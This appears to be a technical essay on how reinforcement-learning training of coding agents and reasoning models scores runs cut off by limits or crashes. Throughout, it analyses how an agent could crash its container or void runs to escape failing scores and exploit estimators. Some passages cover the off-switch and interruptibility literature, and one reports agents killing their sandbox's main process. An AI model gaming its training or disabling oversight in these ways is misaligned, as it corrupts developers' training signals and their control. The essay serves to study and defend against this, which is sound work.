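Half credit for a fix submitted automatically at the limit still gives the agent a reason to submit it sooner. If the fix has a chance p of passing, the agent's expected score is p if it submits and p/2 if it runs into the limit. Running into the limit raises the expected score only if the extra work more than doubles the chance of passing. A wrong fix scores 0 either way, so using up the budget doesn't improve the score for a failure. The system also shows the agent how many turns remain after every turn, as Pardo and colleagues advise for limits that are part of the task.

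The developers compared this design with DeepSWE's rule, which gives cut-off runs no reward and masks them. Under that rule, the reward declined continuously and training collapsed. The reward grew steadily with forced submission and half credit, though the runs also became longer, which slowed training slightly. The final agent solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 57.8% before reinforcement learning.

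DeepSWE itself trained successfully with the mask. *SWE-Master* attributes this to DeepSWE going straight to reinforcement learning on simpler tasks, whereas the SWE-Master agent had first learned from about 60,000 examples of long runs. That is plausible, but the developers didn't test it. Their comparison also changes two things at once, because half credit rewards working patches and also lets the other cut-off runs count as failures. Training had also collapsed when every cut-off run scored 0 without a mask, which suggests the credit for working patches mattered a good deal. Giving that credit while masking the cut-off runs that failed the tests would help separate the two effects.

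Testing the current state measures what the agent has finished, while a forecast estimates how the run would have ended. Suppose an agent has found the cause of a bug but hasn't changed any code when the server crashes. The tests give it 0, while a good forecast might give it 0.7. Until a working patch exists, testing the current state is as harsh as the failure rule. But it is much harder to exploit than a forecast, because the agent earns nothing for looking close to a solution unless it passes the tests.

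The method also works only if the files survive. *SWE-Master* masks container failures mainly because containers sometimes fail to start for reasons unrelated to the agent, but its definition of a container failure also includes environment crashes. An agent that ran its container out of memory would therefore apparently avoid the 0 it would get for a wrong fix.

### Resuming from a snapshot

Developers could also save snapshots during a run so that, if it breaks, the agent can continue from the latest one on another machine until it earns a real score. Each snapshot would contain the agent's conversation so far, the container's files and, ideally, the container's memory and running programs.

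If the break had nothing to do with the run, the resumed run has the same chance of success as the original had. Its score is a fair but noisy estimate of how the original would have ended. Developers could reduce the noise by finishing the run several times from the same snapshot and averaging the scores. Two successes in four continuations would give the broken run a score of 0.5.

The agent's incentive to crash the container depends on when the system saves. Suppose it takes a snapshot when the agent has a 50% chance of success, and the agent then writes a bad fix that lowers this to 20%. Crashing the container would undo the fix and restore the 50% chance, much like the free rerun in the earlier example. If the system saved after every command, the agent could undo only its last one. If that command caused the crash, the system could restore the files but leave the command in the conversation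 with an error message, so the agent would have to deal with the crash like any other mistake.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to a remote service, and frequent snapshots of large containers take up storage and time. If training has updated the model before the run resumes, a different version of the agent finishes the run.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a related method for human interruptions, which continues the run in a simulation. In its example, a robot earns reward by staying in a blue cell, and an operator can press a red button to move it away. If the operator uses an ordinary button during training, the robot learns to leave the cell, disable the button and return, for a total reward of 9,945. The modified button switches the robot's inputs to a virtual world in which it is still in the blue cell, while the operator moves the real robot.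 Staying put remains the best policy in the virtual world, so the robot never learns to go to the button. For a coding agent, a restored copy of the container could serve as the virtual world.

### When the agent chooses the moment

Even with perfect estimates, training neither encourages nor discourages an agent from breaking its runs. An agent that breaks half of them gets the same average reward as one that finishes them all, although it leaves half its tasks undone. In the earlier choice between running a project's tests all at once or in batches, both methods would average 0.60 with perfect estimates, so training would not favor the safer one. Developers who want fewer crashes would have to penalize each one.

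Errors in the estimate do more harm when the agent can choose whether the run breaks. Suppose the agent's fix has a 0.1 chance of passing, but the estimator gives it 0.4 because the code looks tidy. The agent gets an average reward of 0.1 if it continues and 0.4 if it crashes the run. If half of the attempts that reach this point continue and half crash, the average reward is 0.25. Crashing then has an advantage of +0.15 and continuing has one of −0.15, so training makes crashes more common. Developers would have to subtract at least 0.3 from the reward for each crash to remove the incentive.

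Applying *SWE-Master*'s half credit to a forecast wouldn't solve this. Half of 0.4 is 0.2, which is still more than 0.1. Halving the credit protects only against estimates that are no more than twice the true chance. Half credit works in *SWE-Master* because the developers halve a test result, which is 0 whenever the patch is wrong.

The agent's behaviour can also keep the estimate from improving. Suppose the estimator learns from finished runs and moves a tenth of the way towards each result. After k finished runs, its estimate will on average be

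0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9ᵏ.

Ten finished runs would bring the estimate down to about 0.2. If the agent crashes 95% of the runs that reach this point, it takes about 200 attempts to get ten finished runs. If the agent crashes all of them, the estimator gets no results to train on and its estimate stays at 0.4. Developers could prevent this by resuming a random sample of the broken runs from snapshots and training the estimator on how they ended.

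The agent can exploit an estimator that is right on average, as the first numerical example showed, even when its own chances stay the same. Suppose a run has a 0.4 chance of success throughout, and at each step the estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. If a server dies at a random moment, the run receives 0.4 on average, which is fair. But if the estimate depends on something the agent can recognize, such as how much code it has written, training can teach it to crash when the estimate is 0.7. The agent doesn't have to see the estimates, because training reinforces the crashes that received higher rewards. With independent estimates at five steps, the estimate would be 0.7 at least once in 97% of runs.

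So the estimate rule is much safer for a fault in a remote server than for a crash that the agent can cause. A fixed time limit is between the two in safety. The agent can't move the limit, but if it knows how many turns remain, it can arrange to be in a situation that the estimate overvalues when the limit arrives.

### Safe interruptibility

AI safety researchers have studied the closely related problem of how to interrupt an agent without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still care more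 about the boxes outside. Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting the interrupted episodes would probably bias the robot too.

They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, as if the agent had decided to act differently for a while. If I is the chance that a situation calls for an interruption and θ is an upper limit on how often one happens, the agent follows

θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its own policy).

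An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually acts as well as an agent that will never be interrupted again, despite these interruptions. The interruptions must still let the agent explore enough, so θ must start below 1 and can approach it only slowly.

Q-learning, which El Mhamdi and colleagues later used in their work on pruning interrupted steps, already has this property. It values the next situation by the best action available there, even if a person is about to make the agent do something else. This is bootstrapping again, because an estimate that assumes free choice replaces the interrupted future. SARSA learns to avoid interruptions, but Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action in its estimates from the agent's own policy.

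They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, could be repaired as easily. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows why these methods are harder to repair. It compares the action an algorithm's policy proposes with what happens after someone modifies that action. An algorithm that simply searches for the policy with the highest total reward finds the best policy for a world with interruptions. If interruptions reduce reward, the agent has an incentive to avoid them, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. Q-learning's objective leads to the best policy for a world without interruptions, so it provides no such incentive.

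Group-relative training is closer to the first kind, because it reinforces whole runs according to their scores. The algorithm won't make a coding agent indifferent to a break, so developers have to create that indifference through the score they record.

Langlois and Everitt also point out a drawback of ignoring modifications. An agent can damage its own body so that it no longer carries out the actions it chooses, and a Q-learning agent won't learn to avoid this kind of damage, for the same reason that it won't learn to resist an off switch. A coding agent that is indifferent to broken runs would likewise have no reason to keep its container working.

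### Utility indifference and its critics

The idea of compensating an agent for what it would otherwise have lost goes back at least to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against humanity. An AI that wants to survive would first take control of the explosives. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to take control of them.

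Armstrong gets this result by adjusting the AI's utility u, the number that measures how good each outcome is for it. In outcomes where the event happens, he replaces u with

u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Here U(E₁) is the average utility if the event happens and U(E₀) is the average if it doesn't, given the same history up to that point. The adjustment makes the two averages equal, and Armstrong proves that the AI's earlier decisions then no longer depend on how likely the event is.

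For a coding agent, the event is a broken run. Suppose unbroken runs from a certain point score 0.3 on average. One in five broken runs from that point leaves behind a working patch and scores 1, and the others score 0, so broken runs average 0.2. The adjustment adds 0.1 to every broken run's score, so those with a working patch get 1.1 and the rest get 0.1. Broken runs then average 0.3 too.

Armstrong would prefer the event to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI can't change. He also warns that the calculation can fail if the AI becomes certain that the event will happen, since U(E₀) then describes an impossible outcome. Developers would have a similar problem if every run of a certain kind broke, because they would have no finished runs to use in estimating the missing score.

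*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event "riggable" if the agent can affect its probability. Its example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. People check 1% of guests, and the robot loses 1 for each wrong wristband decision they find. It earns 1 for each drink it sells to a guest with a wristband. A guest who looks underage has a two-thirds chance of being underage, so giving that guest a wristband loses the robot less than 0.01 on average and makes a sale worth 1 possible. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, including guests who look underage.

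One of their solutions bases the drinks reward on whether the guest would have received a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot can't change the answer by handing out more wristbands. For a coding agent, a comparable event is a hardware fault that would have happened whatever commands the agent ran, but a crash caused by the agent's own memory use is riggable.

The point at which developers calculate the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) analyses a simple version in which an AI that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from the moment it reached the off button. The AI may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button, or by turning itself into a system without one. The paper calls this version brittle and suggests basing the compensation on what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

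Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, reports a deeper objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. The formula subtracts U(E₁), so anything that makes the event's outcome worse also raises the compensation. In our example, suppose the agent stops leaving working patches in runs that are about to break. Broken runs now average 0 and the adjustment rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the agent still gets 0.3 on average and has no reason to prepare for a break. Similarly, an AI that could rewrite itself would have no motive to keep its shutdown function working, because the compensation would make up for any disaster that followed.

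Arbital also discusses a variant that assigns fixed weights, such as 75% to outcomes where nobody presses the button and 25% to outcomes where somebody does. The AI can then buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The ticket always wins in the outcomes without a button press, so the AI acts as if it had a 75% chance of winning. The discard rule has much the same flaw, because an agent that crashes its container whenever its fix is wrong succeeds in every run that developers count.

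Arbital objects that the proofs of safe interruptibility cover only agents that don't reason about themselves or change their own code. Q-learning ignores interruptions because its calculation doesn't include them, but Arbital expects more general AI systems to take them into account. Language-model agents can already do this to some extent. *SWE-Master*'s agent reads how many turns it has left, so it can also reason about what happens when it runs out.

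## Does discarding cut-off runs produce more of them?

Discarding cut-off runs can produce more of them, but it doesn't always. Golubev and colleagues warned that filtering out overlong runs would leave an agent stuck in loops, but they never trained with such a filter. *SWE-Master*'s training collapsed when its developers masked cut-off runs. Other teams have trained the same model under different rules for handling these runs and tracked how often its answers reached the length limit, or how long they grew. Most of these experiments use maths problems, where the model writes one long answer and a run can break only if that answer is too long.

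### Two masks at an 8,000-token limit

The most direct comparison is by He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, from the Chinese company Skywork AI. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 16 answers per problem. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong or cut-off one scored 0. When they trained their released maths model at this limit, about 40% of its answers were too long at first. They compared three rules:

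- With no mask, a cut-off answer counts as a failure in both the group average and the update.
- With a mask applied after averaging, it counts as 0 in the average but the update ignores it. *DAPO*'s filter works this way.
- With a mask applied before averaging, both the average and the update ignore it.

Without a mask, the share of cut-off answers fell steeply and overall training accuracy rose. But accuracy on the finished answers dropped sharply over the first 100 steps and recovered only slightly. He and colleagues explain this by splitting accuracy in two:

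accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy of the finished answers.

A model that goes from finishing 60% of its answers to finishing 90% gains overall even if its finished answers get somewhat worse.

Applying the mask before averaging had the opposite effect. Accuracy on finished answers kept rising, but the share of cut-off answers also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues call this "a form of reward hacking". Applying the mask after averaging gave results in between, and overall accuracy still rose.

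The team then tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which cuts off few answers. All three rules gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024, so the longer answers did not help. Training without a mask also made answers much shorter. The first stage of training the released maths model reduced its average answer length from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy. The team used no mask in its final recipe.

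### How a mask can favour long answers

Masking cut-off answers after averaging still mildly favours finishing, as the earlier example of *DAPO*'s filter showed. Masking them before averaging removes that preference, because the finished answers then have a mean advantage of zero, the same as the cut-off ones.

This explains why masking before averaging doesn't reduce cut-offs, but not why they became more common. That may be because methods that produce better finished answers also take longer. Suppose the model uses a careful method half the time and a quick one otherwise. The careful method finishes 50% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, so it succeeds 35% of the time overall. The quick one finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, so it succeeds 54% of the time.

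When cut-off answers count as failures, the careful method's average advantage is 0.19 below the quick method's, so training favours the quick method. Masking cut-off answers before averaging puts the careful method 0.06 ahead, because only finished answers count. Masking them after averaging leaves it 0.01 behind.

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in He and colleagues' results. With the mask applied before averaging, the careful method replaces the quick one. Cut-offs rise from 30% to 50% and accuracy on finished answers from 64% to 70%, but overall accuracy falls from 45% to 35%. Without a mask, the quick method wins out, so cut-offs fall to 10%, accuracy on finished answers falls to 60%, and overall accuracy rises to 54%.

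### Longer limits

Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) found in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that the best way to treat cut-off answers depended on the length limit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths in four stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage, they trained two versions from the same starting model, masking cut-off answers in one and giving them a negative reward in the other. At the start, about 30% of answers exceeded the first limit.

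Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, scores were slightly lower with masking. The final scores below are percentages on two maths competitions and two versions of LiveCodeBench, the set of programming problems used to test DeepCoder.

| Test | Masked, tested at 32,000 | Penalized, tested at 32,000 | Masked, tested at 64,000 | Penalized, tested at 64,000 |
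|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The differences in maths are small. The team puts the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 points between two scores is not much more than chance would produce. The gap on the newer programming problems is larger, at about 3 points. It also counts against Agentica's argument that masking prepares a model for a longer limit, because the penalized model was still ahead at 64,000 tokens.

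These scores don't measure how often answers were cut off, but the team reports that the average answer length in the 8,000-token stage fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 in the first 600 steps. The team preferred the mask at this stage, so that run probably used it. If so, a model can learn to write shorter answers even when its cut-off answers are discarded.

Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia attribute the benefit of masking at 8,000 tokens to the large share of answers that would have been wrongly penalized without it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork's model began with even more cut-off answers and gained nothing from masking. The teams also used different starting models and problems, and Nvidia's first stage used relatively simple questions.

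In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and several universities, made a third comparison. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, one from before and one from after its developers tuned it to follow instructions, with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Masking substantially improved accuracy on six maths benchmarks at the 8,000-token limit but helped much less at 20,000. The masked model wrote shorter answers than the unmasked one at 8,000 tokens but longer ones at 20,000.

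The result at 8,000 tokens is surprising, since a model that loses reward for long answers should learn to shorten them. The grading may partly explain it. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe weaker models that state the correct answer and then ramble until they reach the limit. The grader still scores these answers 1, so training without a mask reinforces the rambling. Masking removes that reward, much as Together AI's filter removes the reward for fixes that an agent never submits.

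They also measured the share of cut-off answers that were stuck repeating themselves, by searching backwards from the cut for repeated text. This share gradually rose when they trained the instruction-tuned model without a mask, but fell and stayed low when they used one.

This may not contradict Golubev and colleagues' warning, because the measure is a share of the cut-off answers, not of all answers. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are cut off without a mask and 6 of those repeat, a share of 60%. If masking raised the number of cut-offs to 30 and 9 of those repeated, the share would fall to 30% even though the number of repeating answers rose from 6 to 9. To test the warning, developers would need the number of repeating answers per 100 attempts.

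### Masking some answers, or most of a batch

Li and colleagues tested whether masking fewer answers would reduce growth in answer length. On programming problems, they masked a random subset of the eligible answers and varied its size. By default, their experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Masking a larger share made answers grow faster and level off closer to the limit. But the effect was far from proportional to the share, since masking 30% of the eligible answers made answer length grow about as fast as masking every cut-off answer.

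Higher shares also made the model's answers to the same problem grow similar sooner. With a lower share, accuracy improved for longer and peaked higher.

With a training limit of 4,000 tokens, their full method solved 37.7% of the LiveCodeBench v6 problems in their test set, compared with 35.9% for a version of *DAPO* without a mask. When they raised the test limit to 8,000 tokens, the scores were 38.7% and 36.3%. The full method also chose its sampling temperature differently, so not all of this gain comes from the mask. The mask doesn't account for all of the growth in length either, because Li and colleagues found that Qwen3 models tend to write longer answers during training anyway, while the older Qwen2.5 models write about the same amount or less.

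Masking can also stall training without changing how often runs are cut off. Verma's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which much of the model's sound reasoning was longer than the limit. The training software masked most of the batch, which left too few attempts in each group for their scores to differ, and the reward stopped improving. Verma's remedy was to raise the limit.

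We can estimate how quickly this happens. Suppose each group has eight attempts and half of all finished attempts succeed. If the mask is applied before averaging, a group is useful for training only when it has at least one finished success and one finished failure. When 40% of attempts are cut off, 89% of groups are useful. That share falls to 51% when 70% of attempts are cut off, and to 10% when 90% are. If the mask is applied after averaging, 73% of groups are still useful when 70% of attempts are cut off, because a finished success can also be compared with a cut-off attempt.

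Verma advises developers to track the share of each batch that such settings drop, because the loss curve alone doesn't show whether a model lacks data or can't learn.

### A case where penalizing cut-offs produced more of them

Counting cut-off answers as failures usually makes them rarer. *PAEC* (2026) trained a reasoning model with a short limit. About a tenth of answers were cut off at first, but the share fell quickly and stayed low. An agent that works in turns can respond differently, however.

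Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to repair scientific software, with eight attempts per task, each limited to 50 turns and 65,536 tokens. When cut-off attempts counted as failures, the reward rose at first and then collapsed below its starting point. The agent was writing less than a third as many tokens per turn as before, so it got less done in each turn and ran out of turns more often. The resulting penalties pushed it to write even less.

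The team then masked attempts that reached either limit but kept their scores in the group average. In one of the two software projects they used, the share of cut-off attempts fell from 39.5% to 6.6%, and the average score on tasks held out of training rose from 0.36 to 0.86. In the other, the share fell from 34.1% to 23.8%, and the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.57.

Discarding cut-off runs therefore doesn't necessarily produce more of them. But Geng and colleagues discarded theirs only partly, because the zeros still lowered the average, which favoured finishing, as in *SynPlanResearch-R1*. The results also come from single training runs, with held-out sets of only 14 and 21 tasks, and the agent's instructions identified the faulty line of code.

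### Why the results differ

Whether the average includes cut-off runs seems to matter a great deal. Of these experiments, only Skywork's varied this while keeping the rest of the training the same, and only masking before averaging made cut-offs more common. Readers can infer little about the incentive from a report that a team "masked" its long answers unless the report also gives the baseline.

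The quality of the cut-off runs matters too. As the earlier arithmetic showed, masking a run before averaging has the same effect as giving it the average score of the others, b. Counting it as a failure gives it 0. If it had a chance q of succeeding with more room, the ideal score would be q, so the mask is closer to the ideal when

q > b/2.

If finished answers succeed half the time, masking is the more accurate rule for cut-off answers with more than a 25% chance of being right. That chance is often high under a short limit, which interrupts a lot of sound reasoning, and lower under a long limit, which mostly catches answers that would never have finished. Liu, Liu and colleagues found this pattern in their cut-off answers, which were more often repetitive at a limit of 20,000 tokens than at 8,000. The pattern fits the fading benefit of masking in both their results and Nvidia's.

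The choice of rule matters more when more runs are cut off. At a 32,000-token limit, few answers may be affected, so even a bad rule would change the final score only a little. When most of a batch is cut off, as in Verma's run, neither rule can recover what the model would have learned if those attempts had finished, and raising the limit is a better solution.

### Longer answers or an escape from failure?

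None of these experiments shows that a model learned to run into the limit because it was about to fail. A rise in cut-offs could come from voiding or from a drift towards longer answers, as in the example with the careful method. The usual training curves look the same in both cases.

Half of the careful method's answers are cut off, and 70% of the rest are correct. If the cut-off answers would also have been correct 70% of the time, the method is just slow, and the limit cuts off right and wrong answers at the same rate. If all of them would have been wrong, the method succeeds only 35% of the time, and most of its failures are hidden because they never finish. Both versions have the same cut-off rate and the same accuracy on finished answers, so training under either mask treats them identically.

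In Skywork's test at 32,000 tokens, He and colleagues found that models trained with and without a mask reached the same score. This doesn't settle whether masking leads to more cut-off runs, because a model that hit the limit only on problems it couldn't solve would lose no accuracy.

A correlation between cut-offs and difficulty wouldn't show whether discarding cut-off runs produces more of them either, because hard problems need longer answers even before training. A better test would let the cut-off answers continue, score them, and compare the results from early and late in training. If cut-off answers became less likely to be right while finished answers stayed as accurate as before, the cut-offs would be removing mainly wrong answers. But the same result could occur because the problems the model still struggled with were the ones that took longest.

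Length limits are also a poor place to look for voiding, because a model has to write thousands of tokens without giving an answer to reach an 8,000-token limit. Composer, by contrast, could void a run with one malformed tool call. During training, an agent is much more likely to make a single bad call by chance than to keep writing until it is cut off, and it can make that call when an attempt starts to go wrong.

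### An experiment that could tell them apart

A decisive experiment would give an agent an easy way to void a run and measure how well the run was going when the agent used it. Developers could give a coding agent a command that always ends the run without a score and has no other effect. The agent would have no ordinary reason to use this command on hard tasks, as it might with a command that uses a lot of memory. Developers would first train the agent to use the command in, say, 5% of its opportunities, regardless of how the work was going. Otherwise the agent might never try it, and training would have nothing to reinforce.

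They would then train copies of this agent on the same tasks under the three rules. They would discard voided runs before averaging for one set of copies, score them 0 for another, and estimate the missing scores for a third. Each rule would need several copies because training runs can differ by chance.

To measure the chance of success, the developers would save snapshots at random moments, whether or not the agent voided the run next. From each snapshot, they would let the agent finish the task 16 times with the command disabled. This would estimate p, the chance of success at that moment, with a standard error of at most 0.125. They would then compare how often the agent voided runs at different values of p.

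Each rule should produce a different pattern of voiding. When the chance of success is p, continuing earns p on average, while voiding earns b under the discard rule, 0 under the failure rule and p under a perfect estimate. The table shows the push towards voiding, which is what voiding earns minus what continuing earns, when b is 0.5.

| Rule | Push towards voiding at p = 0.2 | Push towards voiding at p = 0.8 |
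|---|---|---|
| Discard before averaging | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Failure, scored 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Perfect estimate | 0 | 0 |

If discarding teaches the agent to escape failure, voiding should become more common when p is below the average and rarer when p is above it. Drift would instead change the voiding rate by about the same amount at every p. An imperfect estimate should encourage voiding wherever the estimate is higher than p. A fourth set of copies, with voided runs masked after averaging, would test whether the value of p below which voiding is advantageous falls with the baseline.

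The comparison should be between good and bad moments within the same task, because an agent might void more often on hard tasks just by recognizing the type of task, without responding to how the attempt was going. It can respond to that only if it can see signs of failure, so half the tasks could let the agent run some of the tests before it submits. A stronger link between p and voiding on those tasks would suggest that the agent was using the test results.

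One more control would separate the effect of the agent's choices from the effect of losing data. For every run that an agent in the discard group voided, the developers would delete a random run on the same task from the training data of a second copy that had no voiding command. Both copies would learn from the same number of runs, but only the first could influence which runs were removed. After training, the developers would restore the command in the second copy and measure how often it voided runs at each p.

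About 1,000 saved moments at each level of p would be enough to detect a modest change. If the agent voids 5% of the time, the standard error for one copy would be about 0.7 percentage points, so a rise to 10% would be easy to detect. The continuations would use the most compute, at 16,000 runs per level for each copy tested, but developers could avoid much of that by using short tasks.

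## Can an agent's own doing be told from a machine fault?

Most developers discard runs that a machine fault broke and score runs that the agent broke. *SWE-Master*, for example, masked container failures and graded runs that hit a limit. This works only if developers can tell the causes apart. If an agent can make its own crash look like a machine fault, its run will be discarded instead of scored.

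Separating agents' failures from machine faults can affect many trials. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, set aside roughly 27% of Terminal-Bench trials as infrastructure errors before they analysed why agents failed. Developers also disagree about simple cases, such as an agent that runs out of time. *BrainBench* (2026), which tests agents on recordings of brain activity, counts this as the agent's failure and doesn't allow a rerun. *KISS* (2026), which tests agents on earth-science simulations, counts it as an infrastructure failure if the agent was still working at the 60-minute limit. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests customer-support agents, excludes the result if the sandbox timed out, but counts it as the agent's failure if the agent's own program did.

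Some systems treat an agent's own act as a machine fault. *AOS-Bench* (2026) left 36 trials unscored because they stopped before grading. Faults in the test system stopped 34, but the other two stopped because the model refused to continue. *Orchard* (2026), a training framework, retries a run with more processors and memory if it attributes the crash to exhausted resources, so an agent that uses too much memory gets another attempt on a larger machine.

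Failures that look identical in the log can also have different causes. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models manage companies in a simulated supply chain, and the simulation at first recorded every failed model call as an order of zero. One model's calls failed because they exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute, and the failures stopped once the test program stayed within that limit. Another model's calls kept failing because it sometimes used its entire 12,000-token limit on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer.

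### Anthropic's resource experiment

The most detailed evidence on crashes comes from Anthropic, which noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Container software has one setting for the memory it reserves and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount specified for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a run. The leaderboard used a provider that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

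Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict limit to no cap, with the same Claude model, agent program and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the specified resources, with no clear change in the success rate. With no cap, errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strict limit.

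The flat success rate alone is weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Tripling the resources prevented crashes in 3.7% of runs. Even if half of those runs had then succeeded, the success rate would have risen by less than 2 points, which noise could have hidden. But Anthropic also reports seeing agents explore, hit the limit and get killed when they had never been on the way to a correct solution.

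Above three times the specification, the extra resources prevented crashes and also helped the agent solve more tasks. Errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so more than 2 points of the gain must have come from runs that would otherwise have finished and failed. With more memory, the agent could install large packages and run heavy test suites. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

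A Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a Bayesian network shows why a crash can be hard to classify. Some models start by installing Python's standard data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory.

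More memory or a different first command would have prevented this crash, so both the memory limit and the agent's choice caused it. Reading the logs more closely won't reveal a single cause. The developers are deciding who should have prevented the crash. It seems fair to hold the agent responsible if it knew the limit or could have checked it, much as the Farama Foundation treats a time limit as part of the task only if the agent can see how much time remains. Either way, the crash isn't voiding, because nothing suggests that the run was heading for failure when the installation began.

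*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* describes a similar case, in which an agent searched every file on its machine for a piece of text. The search read a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent's command caused this, but an ordinary text search shouldn't be able to crash a machine.

### Comparing crash rates

Many benchmarks come with a reference solution, a fixed set of commands known to solve the task. An auditor can start by running it on the same machines as the agent. If it crashes too, the agent probably isn't to blame. Buchanan and colleagues reran reference solutions as part of their audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 8 of those, the environment or its resource limits were at fault. Their repairs gave the reference solution and the tests at least 1.5 times the resources they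 had used. But a reference solution that finishes shows only that one way of solving the task fits within the limits.

To find out whether training has taught an agent to break runs, the auditor can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The auditor should mix the checkpoints' runs together on the same machines, because Anthropic has noticed, though not formally measured, that pass rates vary with the time of day. If an early checkpoint breaks 2% of 1,000 runs and a late one breaks 5% of 1,000, the difference is more than three standard errors. That doesn't show that the agent is voiding its failing runs, because a model that has learned to test its work more thoroughly will also use more memory, which can break runs too.

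In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) monitored lost sessions throughout a training run for teams of agents. Every one to three days, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments, and they eventually fixed faults that killed sessions in 49 of those environments. They warn that when an environment wrongly returns a zero, the error tends to correlate with what the agent was doing, so it biases training rather than just adding noise. Some agents also ended their own sessions by killing the sandbox's main process or moving system libraries. Zarov and colleagues describe this as probing the platform and don't say whether those agents were failing.

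The auditor should therefore also check how each run was going before it broke, for example by counting the tests its code had passed. The result can depend on how the run broke. More than half of the failed trials in Buchanan and colleagues' evaluation ended in a timeout, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs they graded had already solved the task. Extending the time limit to as much as 32 times the original left few timeouts for most models and closed a 20-point gap between two agent programs that both used GPT 5.4. Many of the timed-out runs had apparently been slow, whereas the runs that hit Anthropic's memory limit had mostly been failing.

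### Replaying and resuming a broken run

Reading the transcript is the easiest way to look for a cause, but it is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that on a benchmark for this purpose, language models identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time at best. Shah instead returns to a step, lets the agent choose again and runs the task forward many times, to find the last step at which a new choice still changes how often the run ends badly. Applied to crashes, this would show when the agent became committed to one. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with known answers, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

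An auditor can also rerun the agent's exact commands on a fresh machine with the same memory limit. If the container crashes every time, the commands are enough to cause the crash under that limit. If it never crashes, the original crash probably had a cause outside the run, such as another job using too much of the machine's memory.

But a replay can differ from the original run without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of an environment where tools fail at random, then ran a fixed policy from five restored copies of each state. The five replays always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the sequence of random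 numbers that decided which calls failed. Once they restored that position, every replay matched the original. An auditor therefore has to compare a replay with the original run, because comparing replays only with each other would have missed this error.

The most informative test is to resume the run from a snapshot taken just before the break. According to *Belayer* (2026), which describes a recovery system for agent training, all parts of a usable snapshot must come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (2026) can save or restore a sandbox in milliseconds because it saves only what has changed.

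The auditor can then run the same command with a higher memory limit, or keep the limit and let the agent choose a different command. If a change prevents the crash, the limit or command it replaced was necessary for the crash. In the Bayesian network example, either change could prevent it.

### Forty resumed runs

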